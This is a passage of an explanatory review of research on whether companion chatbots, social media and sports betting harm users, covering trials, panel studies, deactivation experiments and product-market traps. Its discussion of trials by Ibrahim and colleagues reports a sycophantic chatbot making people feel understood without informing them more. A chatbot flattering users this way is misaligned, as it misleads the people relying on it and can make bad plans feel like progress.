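The products differ too. Sunnie sends people off to do other things, often with other people, and students used Flourish for about 5 to 20 minutes a week. Guingrich and Graziano's participants talked to Replika for over an hour a week, and the conversation was the whole activity. The Flourish trial is therefore not evidence that companion apps relieve loneliness, and the Replika trial is not evidence against wellbeing apps. No trial in the table compares a purpose-built app with a general chatbot, so we can't say how much of Flourish's advantage comes from its design rather than its easier comparison.

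The French trial, which found harm after 28 days of personal conversations, may differ from the others mainly in size. It had over 12,000 participants, enough to detect an effect far too small to show up among Guingrich and Graziano's 155. The two results are compatible if personal use does a little harm on average.

All these trials also gave chatbots to people who might never have chosen to use one in that way. This makes the comparison fair, but it changes who is in the study. People who seek out a companion app on their own may need it more than the average participant, enjoy it more, or use it for four hours a night rather than the ten minutes a researcher might request. Researchers have mostly had to rely on panel studies to learn about them.

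### A year of ordinary use

Loneliness may lead people to chatbots as well as the other way round, which is the problem of reverse causation. In a simple model of repeated surveys,

Lₜ₊₁ = a·Lₜ + b·Cₜ

Cₜ₊₁ = c·Cₜ + d·Lₜ

where Lₜ is how lonely a person is in survey t and Cₜ is how much they use chatbots for company. The terms a and c describe how far loneliness and use persist from one survey to the next. If d is above zero, lonely people turn to chatbots, and if b is above zero, people who use chatbots more go on to become lonelier. In a single survey, either one would make loneliness and use go together.

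*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports data of this kind from a year-long panel. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all of them. In any one survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

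The answer depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. The earlier finding that both b and d were above zero came from a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. The evidence that chatbots make people lonelier therefore comes only from the single question.

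According to the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn's explanation is that a sense of social connection is part of a person's stable self-image and hard to change in four months, while feelings of isolation change more easily. This explanation would fit a real but shallow effect.

Measurement error could also produce this pattern. Two people might both rate their isolation at 3 out of 5 in spring, though one is really at 2.5 and the other at 3.5. The lonelier one is more likely to be using a chatbot. By summer neither has changed, but they round differently and answer 2 and 4. The chatbot user now seems to have become more isolated, because her spring answer understated how isolated she already was. A single question is usually noisier than a longer scale, so this error would be more likely to affect the single-question measure, which is where Folk and Dunn found the effect.

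The researchers also asked about events that might have caused both loneliness and chatbot use, such as a move, a breakup or a new baby. Chatbot use did not increase after any of these events, so sudden upheavals are less likely to explain the result. A gradual problem, like the failing marriage mentioned earlier, would not have counted as an event. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

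*Living with AI Companions* followed Character.AI users, who were already committed to a companion app, for a year. Among the 331 who still used chatbots at the end, the number who described their relationship with the chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start, whatever their reasons for using them, used them more for companionship a year later.

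The study's subtitle states that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through lower human interaction. The numbers behind this are small. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct association with their wellbeing a year later. Instead, *Living with AI Companions* found an indirect route. At the follow-up, people who were 1 SD above average in intensity of use were 0.17 SD below average in the time they spent with others in person, and each SD of time with others went with about 0.14 SD of wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives

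−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 SD

which would be imperceptible to any individual.

The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, when they also measured later chatbot use and wellbeing. A man whose closest friends had moved away would report fewer hours with people, more hours with a chatbot and lower wellbeing, just as he would if the chatbot had displaced his friends. The people who answered the second survey had also started out with lower wellbeing than those who didn't answer it, so they may not represent Character.AI users in general, even though the researchers adjusted for this.

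Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, avoided questionnaires altogether. They collected everything that 3,451 Replika users had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They then matched these people with similar Reddit users who didn't use Replika, and compared how the two groups' language had changed. If Y is how often a group uses lonely language, the estimate is

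(Y_after − Y_before) for Replika users − (Y_after − Y_before) for similar others

This comparison removes fixed differences between the groups and changes that affected everyone on Reddit. After people joined the forums, they expressed more emotion and grief and wrote more about other people, but they also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. People may join a Replika forum because their lives have just got worse, and matching on old posts can't fully correct for that. A first post is also a poor marker of when someone began using the app. In February 2023, near the start of the period, Replika's developer removed erotic role-play, and users went to these forums to mourn companions they felt they had lost. Some of the grief that Yuan and colleagues detected may have come from that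 loss rather than from using the app.

OpenAI has far more data than any of these researchers. Alongside the trial with MIT, it analyzed over 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed users. According to Engadget, the results showed the same general link between time spent and loneliness. The number of interactions makes the estimate of that link very precise but doesn't help explain the link, because the lonely people in the data chose for themselves how much to use ChatGPT.

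### Who gains and who loses?

An average effect close to zero could mean that chatbots hardly affect anyone, or that they help some people and harm others. Surveys of users suggest the second. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and sorted them into seven profiles, including people who seemed to have gained social confidence and people at risk of becoming more isolated. The amount of chatbot use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did. However, if heavy use leads to problematic use, which then leads to loneliness, an analysis that includes problematic use could make heavy use look harmless.

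What people talk about may matter as well. An earlier Stanford study of companion users found that those who confided more in their chatbots had lower wellbeing, especially if they had little support offline. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* notes that confiding in another person tends to have the opposite effect. One reason could be that a chatbot has nothing of its own to confide in return. Or the low wellbeing may have come first, with people confiding in a chatbot because they had a serious problem and nobody else to tell.

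In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who already trusted the chatbot and tend to become attached in human relationships felt lonelier and more dependent on it during the study. This too is an association, because researchers can't randomly assign temperament, though they did follow these people from the start.

The randomized trials give less support to the idea of a vulnerable group. Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy did not have stronger effects on people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Cachia and colleagues found no group of students, by background or by initial mental health, for whom Flourish worked significantly better or worse. Luettgau and colleagues checked whether the average hid individuals who had got worse. Between 6% and 8% of people developed notable symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up, but the share was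 much the same whether they had discussed a personal problem or a hobby, so the advice does not appear to explain those cases.

These checks are weaker than they sound, because a trial needs many more people to detect a difference in effect between groups than to detect an average effect. The trials also included few of the people one would worry about most. Luettgau and colleagues used a general sample and a single short conversation for safety reasons, and filtered out any harmful advice before participants could read it. At most, their results show that a brief, supervised chat rarely harms an ordinary adult.

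Dunn says we don't yet know whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who may be especially vulnerable to further isolation. She also thinks the student trial's result might not apply to isolated older adults, since students have plenty of chances to meet people. A widower who can't easily leave the house doesn't have the option of texting a friendly first-year student. His realistic alternative may be an evening of YouTube. In De Freitas's experiments, the AI companion left people less lonely than YouTube did, but the researchers measured loneliness only right after people had finished.

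## What changes when people stop using social media or AI?

The chatbot trials described so far mostly gave people a product that they might not have chosen. In a deactivation experiment, researchers instead recruit people who already use a product and pay a randomly chosen group to give it up for a set time. The results apply to established users, for whom the novelty wore off long ago. Researchers can also observe what people do with the freed time.

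Short experiments in which people quit a product can understate the harm it has done, though, because quitting doesn't simply undo the effects of having started. In the habit model, Tomas would feel worse for three weeks after quitting an app that was bad for him, so a two-week experiment would make the app look beneficial. Lost friendships also take time to replace. If the app kept Tomas from making two friends at a climbing club, a month without it may only get him to his first few sessions.

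### Facebook before two elections

Most of the evidence comes from studies of social media. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. People spent less time online and more time socializing with family and friends, but also watched more television alone. Their subjective wellbeing improved by 0.09 SD. They held less polarized political views but knew less about the news, so whether the month was good for them depends partly on whether being well informed counts towards welfare.

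Several weeks after the experiment, people who had deactivated their Facebook accounts were still using the app about 22% less than the comparison group. At the start, the median user had wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. After deactivating, people asked for less to give it up again. Either they had expected to miss it more than they did, or a month away had weakened the habit. Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual ways of valuing Facebook may overstate its worth to users.

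Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. They worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, under an agreement that gave the independent academics the final say over the analysis. 17,802 Facebook users and 13,480 Instagram users completed the experiment. The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because everyone gave up the platform for a while, both groups had a similar idea of what the study was about.

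Afterwards, people reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Quitting Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 SD, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result is less certain because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the 61 outcomes in the wider study. Either effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Facebook effect is roughly 22% of the average effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioral therapy, and the Instagram effect is roughly 15%.

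The effects may have been small partly because people replaced Facebook and Instagram with other apps. The researchers tracked app use on the phones of more than a quarter of participants. Quitting Facebook cut use of its app by 37 minutes a day but total phone use by only 9 minutes. Quitting Instagram cut use of its app by 20 minutes a day and had no clear effect on total phone use. The Instagram estimate therefore measures the effect of replacing Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, not the effect of spending those 20 minutes with friends. Participants in the 2018 experiment reported a larger shift to offline activities, but they were estimating their own time use.

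The effects may also be larger for some people than the average suggests. Quitting Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24, while the estimates for other groups were less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero. For Facebook, the effect was larger among people over 35. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, and the differences between the four Instagram groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062). The result for young women fits widespread concerns about Instagram, but it needs to be replicated.

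Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those who did may have been unusually ready for a break. The election may also have affected the results, since emotional state in the comparison group worsened by 0.07 to 0.09 SD around election day. But quitting didn't help politically engaged people significantly more than others, so political content probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

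Allcott and colleagues also used their data to check the methods that most studies of social media rely on. They re-estimated the effect of Facebook and Instagram without the random assignment, first by comparing different users and then by following the same users over time. These estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is a good reason for caution about the panel studies of companion AI, which use similar methods.

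### Larger effects, and none

Seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week found an average improvement of 0.11 SD, about twice the later estimates. Individual results ranged from 0.02 SD in a study of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a study of 140. Experiments that small can easily miss a real effect or greatly exaggerate one.

Recent meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, have found less benefit from quitting. In 2025, Laura Lemahieu and colleagues combined ten abstinence experiments with about 4,700 participants and found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. In 2024, Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 social media experiments and also found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results only weakly contradict the large experiment, because even with 4,700 people the margin of error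 is at best almost 0.06 SD, so an effect of the size found for Facebook would be hard to detect. The evidence fits a small average benefit from a few weeks without one platform and is hard to reconcile with a large benefit.

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied the arrival of Facebook instead. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages in 2004 and 2005, so the researchers could compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges still waiting. They estimated that Facebook worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and attributed this mainly to students comparing themselves unfavorably with others.

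Because whole colleges got access together, this estimate includes the effect on students of their classmates' use, even for students who never joined. The deactivation experiments leave this effect out. But Facebook then had no news feed and far fewer users, so it is only loosely comparable to today's product.

Court filings made public in November 2025 describe a deactivation study, code-named Mercury, that Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs, who include US school districts, allege that Meta then stopped the work and hid the findings. Meta replied that it had stopped because the method was flawed. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, argued that the study showed only that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt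 better when they quit.

Stone's objection applies to every experiment of this kind, because participants always know whether they have given up Facebook. Giving the comparison group a short break helps, but people still know whether they stayed off for one week or six. The effects are also small enough for expectations to matter. In the 2020 experiment, the average change was equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes", and slightly wishful answers could produce a change of that size. But Meta's reply gives no reason to think that Facebook was good for these users, and people may believe a product is bad for them because of their experience with it.

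### Habit and self-control

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) divide the claim that people are addicted to their phones into two parts that they could test. The first is habit formation, where using a product today makes people use it more later. The second is a self-control problem, where people plan to use it less but don't follow through. In their 2020 experiment, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their screen time.

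To test whether social media use is habitual, the researchers paid one group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group was still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. If use didn't depend on habit, it should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

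To test for self-control problems, the researchers let another group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group used them, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. A person with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay, because they could cut back without the limits. The effect stayed steady, so people weren't just trying out a new feature. However, the researchers had guided participants through setting the limits, and a setting that users must find for themselves would probably reduce use less.

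Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, without self-control problems. The estimated reduction was below 10 minutes for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), adds that people seem to pay little attention to how habits form and to be only partly aware of their self-control problems. This makes them more like short-sighted Tomas than like Becker and Murphy's far-sighted consumer.

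People can use something too much and still be better off having it. The people paid to cut down improved by 0.09 SD on an index of wellbeing, but mostly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety showed no clear change. The researchers estimated the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, well below what people typically ask to be paid to give up a platform. On these figures, most users would benefit from using social media somewhat less but would be worse off if they had to quit.

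### Users who wish a platform did not exist

That conclusion relies on the payments people ask for, which may reflect a fear of being left out. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram or had friends who did.

The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. A computer would draw an offer, and anyone whose asking price was lower could receive the full offer, so students gained nothing by exaggerating. Next, the researchers asked for the students' price if the other participating students at their university had also been asked to quit for money. Finally, students chose between leaving things as they were and having all participating students quit, including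 themselves, and they could give up money to get the outcome they preferred.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The same people who wanted $55 to give up TikTok would, on average, have paid $24 to be rid of it together. To see how both can be true, let u(1, X) be what the platform is worth to someone who uses it when a share X of others do, and u(0, X) what life is worth to someone who doesn't use it while others do. Set the value of a world where nobody uses it, u(0, 0), at zero. Then

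payment to quit alone = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the platform's existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = u(1, X)

For the average TikTok user, the first line is $55 and the second is −$24, so u(0, X) must be −$79. Using TikTok leaves this person $24 worse off than if nobody used it, but being the only one without it would leave them $79 worse off, so they keep using it and would refuse a modest payment to stop. An independent check on the $79 figure comes from students who didn't use TikTok, who would have paid $65 on average for the others to quit.

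Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Unlike the self-control problems above, it doesn't require anyone to be impulsive or mistaken. When the researchers asked people why they used a platform they would rather live without, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

To test whether students just liked the idea of a world with less technology, the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation and map apps, which few people feel left out for not using. The average value of everyone keeping these apps was clearly positive, so a general dislike of apps or technology companies doesn't explain the results.

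The exact amounts are less certain. Only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study. The mass deactivation depended on recruiting two thirds of a university's students, which never happened, and participants in the Instagram survey thought it had about a 45% chance of going ahead. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubt about the deactivation doesn't seem to have produced the result. The result is also weaker for Instagram, where the median user would still have wanted to be paid $10 for everyone to quit.

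Because of the trap, deactivation experiments in which people quit individually can find a small benefit even when the platform does a good deal of harm to the group. Someone who leaves Instagram while their friends stay gets some relief but also misses invitations and jokes. If the whole group left, they might gain more.

Australia is now testing collective withdrawal on a national scale. Since December 10, 2025, large platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. In January 2026, the government announced that the platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That number doesn't measure anyone's welfare, and it doesn't establish how many children stopped using social media, because one child may have had several accounts or opened a new one with a false age.

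The effect on welfare will be hard to estimate because the rules cover every Australian child under 16 at once. Researchers could compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, but teenagers in the two groups are often friends. If a 16-year-old finds Instagram duller because younger friends have left, the rules have affected the comparison group too.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues applied the deactivation design to AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The one-day break, like the one-week break in the Facebook experiment, was meant to give both groups a similar experience of the study.

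Productivity was the most frequent purpose of AI use for 84.4% of these people, and a fifth said they never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

Loneliness nevertheless fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also reported more social support (0.10 SD) and more frequent in-person contact (0.18 SD). In daily surveys they reported more social interactions, and the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. Time spent working did not differ detectably between the groups.

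Some people seem to have turned to other people instead of the chatbot. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the two-week group mentioned going to friends, family or colleagues for something they would otherwise have asked AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work. Another 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they used their devices less. Overall, 41.5% described better social interactions, 42.3% described little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed interactions.

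The loneliness estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Zhao and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, and the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. People who have just given up AI for two weeks may be inclined to report that it was good for them.

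Participants' emotional state didn't change significantly, which is some evidence against that explanation. If people had been giving flattering answers in general, they would probably have reported better moods too. The result is also evidence against severe withdrawal, at least on average. But the researchers admitted only people who would stop for $40 a week, and 2,895 of the 7,900 users they screened were willing. The people who would find it hardest to stop were probably among the unwilling.

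The effect of stopping on loneliness was unrelated to how many minutes a day people had used AI. This is evidence against AI crowding out human contact simply by taking up time, because the heaviest users should then have gained the most from stopping. The effect was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. People who adopted ChatGPT early may also differ in other ways, since nobody randomly assigned them to start early.

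### After people went back to AI

Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone was free to use AI again, the two-week group was still 0.16 SD less lonely. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, which they hadn't at the end of their two weeks. They may have stayed less lonely because they had renewed friendships that then continued without further effort.

Dropout makes this result less certain. At the end of the experiment, 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the one-day group were still answering surveys. By the follow-up, these shares had fallen to 76% and 66%. If people left the one-day group because they had busy social lives, those who remained would be lonelier than the group as a whole, and the two-week group would look better by comparison.

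If the people missing from the two-week group were similar to those who stayed, the missing third of the one-day group would have to be nearly half an SD less lonely than the rest of their group for this bias to explain the whole difference (0.16 / 0.34 ≈ 0.47), which seems unlikely. But if the missing people in the one-day group were only about 0.1 SD less lonely, the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

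It is also unclear whether people changed how much they used AI. In the follow-up survey, the two-week group reported using it 0.43 standard deviations less than the one-day group. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, however, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time spent. The records cover fewer people and vary a lot, so they could have missed a real reduction. But if people overstated how much they had cut down, they may also have overstated how much their social lives improved.

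### Chatbots and social media compared

The two sets of results don't show that AI takes the place of other people more than Facebook does, because the experiments removed different things. Facebook users could switch to Instagram, and Instagram users to TikTok. Zhao and colleagues blocked nearly every well-known assistant, so participants couldn't move from ChatGPT to Claude. Their study is closer to taking away all social media than to taking away one platform. A company that wants to measure the effect of its own chatbot would need to leave the others available, and it might find that almost nothing changes because people use a rival instead.

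People who quit social media may also spend the freed time differently from people who quit AI. A bored person who can't open Facebook will find plenty of other apps that relieve boredom. Someone who needs advice on a difficult email and can't ask a chatbot has a reason to ask a colleague, which may lead to them spending more time together. But this applies best to practical questions, because a person who talks to a companion AI at midnight may have nobody else to ask.

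The comparison between social media and companion AI is weakest on network effects. Instagram is worth more to a student when other students use it, and leaving means losing contact with them. A conversation with a companion AI is private, and it is no better or worse if a classmate has a companion too. Giving up the companion doesn't exclude someone from social events. The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found is therefore less likely with companion AI, and the amount people ask to be paid to give up a companion should reflect their own attachment more than other people's use.

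Other kinds of AI can still create a trap through competition. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents how much they would pay to give their teenagers unrestricted AI tools for schoolwork. Parents would pay more when they thought more of the other teenagers had the tools, and social forces raised their willingness to pay by over 60%. Information about possible harms didn't reduce this amount, but it made parents more supportive of banning AI in schools. Like many of the TikTok users, these parents were willing to buy something they might have preferred nobody to have.

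Chatbots can also do harm by weakening human networks. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2025) models a chatbot that competes with an online forum where people help one another, and which becomes more useful as more people join. Suppose the forum is worth 10 to each person when everyone uses it, and proportionally less as people leave, while the chatbot is always worth 6. If 30% of people switch to the chatbot out of curiosity, the forum's value falls to 7. If another 20% follow, it falls to 5, so everyone else does better by switching too, and each person ends up with 6 instead of the original 10. These numbers are illustrative, but the paper proves that the training plan that earns the chatbot's owner the most can leave users worse off than if the chatbot didn't exist.

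Friendship could work in a similar way. Someone whose friends all take their problems to chatbots has fewer people to confide in, even if that person never uses one. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment stopped using AI while almost everyone around them kept using it, and they still found people to talk to. That might be harder for one person who quit in a group that had relied on chatbots for years. An experiment on individuals would then show little benefit from quitting, although the group as a whole had lost a good deal.

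Quitting a companion AI may also hurt in a way that quitting Facebook doesn't, because the user loses the character itself, while someone who leaves Facebook can still call their friends. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that some users feel this loss strongly. We can't learn from participants who used ChatGPT mainly for work how long the feeling lasts, or whether people are better off once it has passed.

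## What does gambling show about products that people keep using to their cost?

Some people keep gambling for years even though they lose savings, sleep and friends because of it. Researchers know much more about them than about people who overuse chatbots, because they can draw on decades of panel studies, bank records, and revenue figures that regulators publish.

Revenue figures also help researchers catch errors in surveys. *A Six-Year Longitudinal Study of Gambling and Problem Gambling in Massachusetts* (Williams, Volberg and colleagues, 2021) followed a cohort of adults with funding from the state's gambling regulator. Between 2015 and 2016, the share who said they played daily lottery games rose from 20% to 35%, but revenue from those games rose only about 5%. The researchers concluded that most of the increase in the survey came from a change to the question, which now listed all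 four games by name.

### What bank records show

*The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes* (Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues, 2021) compares people who gambled different shares of their money, using anonymous records of up to 6.5 million customers of Lloyds, a large British bank. Among customers who made at least one electronic gambling payment in 2018, the median spend for the year was £125 and the mean was £1,345. The half who spent the least therefore accounted for less than 5% of the money.

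People who gambled more were worse off in many ways. After adjusting for age, gender and income, the researchers estimated that people whose gambling took up an extra 10 percentage points of their spending were more likely to take payday loans (1.47% compared with 0.97%) and missed mortgage payments at nearly twice the rate. They also spent 9% less on social activities and were awake on 11.5% more nights, which the researchers inferred from purchases between 1 and 5 a.m. Among 44-year-old women, 50 in 10,000 non-gamblers died within five years, compared with 69 in 10,000 of those who gambled 30% of their money.

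These associations don't establish that gambling caused the harm. Muggleton and colleagues measured most outcomes a month after the gambling, but someone whose life is already going wrong may gamble more and then miss a payment. The mortality estimates adjust only for age and gender, so poverty or illness could explain part of the difference.

The records also show that people can start gambling heavily within six months. Among 2,168 customers who gambled more than a tenth of their spending in the second quarter of 2015, about half had already gambled heavily three years earlier, but 6.9% hadn't gambled at all six months before. Six months later, only 4.6% of the group had stopped.

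### What keeps people playing

Slot machines pay out unpredictably. In the 1950s, Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner found that animals respond quickly and steadily when a reward comes after a varying number of responses, and that they keep going long after the rewards stop. They may persist partly because the change takes a long time to notice. If a machine pays on every tenth spin, a player knows something is wrong after ten straight losses. If it pays on one spin in ten at random, there is about a 4% chance that the next 30 spins will all lose, so even a long losing run could be bad luck.

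Near misses can also increase people's desire to keep playing without increasing their enjoyment. Luke Clark and colleagues reported in 2009 that volunteers on a simulated slot machine found near misses less pleasant than other losses, but wanted to play more after them, provided they had chosen the winning symbol themselves.

Many modern slot machines let people bet on several lines at once. A player who stakes 5 cents on each of 20 lines has bet a dollar. If the only winning line pays 40 cents, the machine plays its winning lights and sounds even though the player has lost 60 cents. Mike Dixon and colleagues found in 2010 that novices' sweat responses to these losses resembled their responses to real wins.

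Of gambling's features, variable rewards have the most plausible counterpart in chatbots. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, and some answers are much better than others, so asking for another version of a romantic scene is like placing another bet. But good conversation is unpredictable too, and variety alone doesn't make a product harmful.

The parallel with near misses is weaker. Users may try again when code almost works, but they can learn from the error and get closer, whereas a near miss on a slot machine doesn't improve the odds on the next spin. A flattering reply could resemble a loss presented as a win if it made a bad business plan feel like progress. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot made people feel more understood without seeming any more informative. These parallels remain hypotheses, because none of the chatbot trials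 described so far varied how predictable the rewards were.

Betting apps and chatbots are more alike in their speed and easy access. In Fortune's *Americans are draining stock portfolios to shovel more money into sports betting*, the clinician Harry Levant points out that people can now bet on the speed of every pitch in a baseball game. A betting app, like a chatbot, is available on the user's phone at any hour, and economists have studied the effects of that access.

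### When betting moved to phones

In 2018, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had banned most sports betting outside Nevada. States then legalized betting at different times, so researchers can study its effects the way they studied the effects of Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges.

*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) examined the transactions of 230,171 households. After states legalized sports betting, net deposits into investment accounts fell by about 14% relative to other states. Households didn't cut back on lotteries or online poker, so the money for betting seems to have come partly from savings. About two thirds of bettors made more than one betting deposit, and bettors deposited more over time, whereas we would expect deposits to fall if novelty were the main attraction.

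Households with little financial room saw their credit card balances rise by about $368 relative to other households, or 8% of the average balance. In the 2026 version of the paper, Baker and colleagues report that the effects were concentrated among frequent bettors and households with low savings. The size of the loss is less certain. In the 2024 version, they estimated that each dollar deposited for betting reduced net investment by just under a dollar, while Semafor's *Sports betting takes a financial toll* reports just over two dollars per dollar wagered.

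In *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio studied the credit reports of a representative sample of about 7 million Americans. Legal sports betting of any kind lowered the average credit score by 0.7 points. In states that already had betting shops, adding online betting lowered it by about 12 points, and bankruptcies and late payments rose. This suggests that easy access matters a great deal, even when people could already place the same bets in person.

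But 12 points is a surprisingly large effect. As The Regulatory Review's *The Consequences of America’s Big Bet on Sports Gambling* notes, the average covers all adults in the sample, including those who never bet. If a fifth of adults bet online and nobody else was affected, bettors' scores would have to fall by 60 points on average, on a scale that usually runs from 300 to 850. Either some bettors suffered severe losses or something else was lowering scores in those states. Industry representatives told Fortune that the pandemic could have distorted such results, but that would require it to have done more damage in the states that had just legalized online betting.

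### Bettors who expect to break even

The industry also argues that people treat their losses as the price of entertainment. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, tested whether bettors know that price. They analyzed 444 frequent bettors who had linked their betting accounts to the study. Over 80% agreed that betting makes sports more enjoyable to watch. On average, the bettors expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents of every dollar they bet.

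The researchers also looked for self-control problems by offering people a bonus for betting less over the next month. Someone who expects to bet more than they would like should value the bonus for helping them cut back as well as for the money. Participants valued it 12% more than they would have without self-control problems. Measured in cents per dollar bet, overoptimism was a much larger problem than lack of self-control.

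Bettors who bet on parlays were the most overoptimistic. A parlay pays out only if several things all happen, so one made up of four even chances wins one time in 16. Sportsbooks promote parlays heavily and reportedly keep 20% to 30% of the money bet on them, compared with about 9% of the money bet overall. People may therefore lose most on the bets they understand least, although overoptimistic people may also be more likely to choose parlays.

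Showing people their past results didn't help. The average bettor already remembered those results accurately but expected to do better in future. A chatbot user could make a similar mistake, remembering that last month's conversations changed little but still expecting next month's to help. Brown and colleagues also invited some bettors to set limits on their betting. Many who recognized their self-control problem declined, perhaps to stay flexible. By contrast, most people in the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues chose to use time limits.

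Bettors varied widely around these averages. The researchers estimate that 10% overestimated their returns by more than 20 cents per dollar, while 9% underestimated them. A tax large enough to correct the average error would therefore discourage some people who made no error. The researchers estimate that even the best uniform tax would achieve only about half the benefit of a policy fitted to each person.

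### Moving in and out of problem gambling

People who gamble harmfully in one year often don't in the next. Williams and colleagues surveyed a Massachusetts cohort five times between 2013 and 2019. The cohort had more problem gamblers than the general population because they had recruited extra people at high risk. Among the 2,087 people who answered every survey, between 52 and 79 were problem gamblers in any one survey, but 167 (8%) were in at least one.

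Half of those 167 met the definition in only one survey, and 6% met it in all five. Most people who developed a problem had been classed as at risk in the previous survey. But only about a fifth of those at risk at the start became problem gamblers during the study, and returning to ordinary recreational gambling was much more common.

Many recoveries didn't last. Of the people who had recovered by the second survey, a third later relapsed, as did 54.5% of those who had recovered by the third survey. By the last survey, 74% of problem gamblers were people who had relapsed. A study that stopped at the first recovery would have overstated how often recovery lasts.

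Some of this movement is probably measurement error, since a person near the cut-off can cross it by answering one question differently. There was also no follow-up for people whose problem first appeared in the final survey, so some episodes counted as short may have continued. But other cohorts show similar movement. *Economic Recession Affects Gambling Participation But Not Problematic Gambling* reports that fewer than 30% of low-risk and problem gamblers in 2007 were in the same category in 2011, and that most low-risk gamblers had improved or stopped.

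### How much harm, and to whom?

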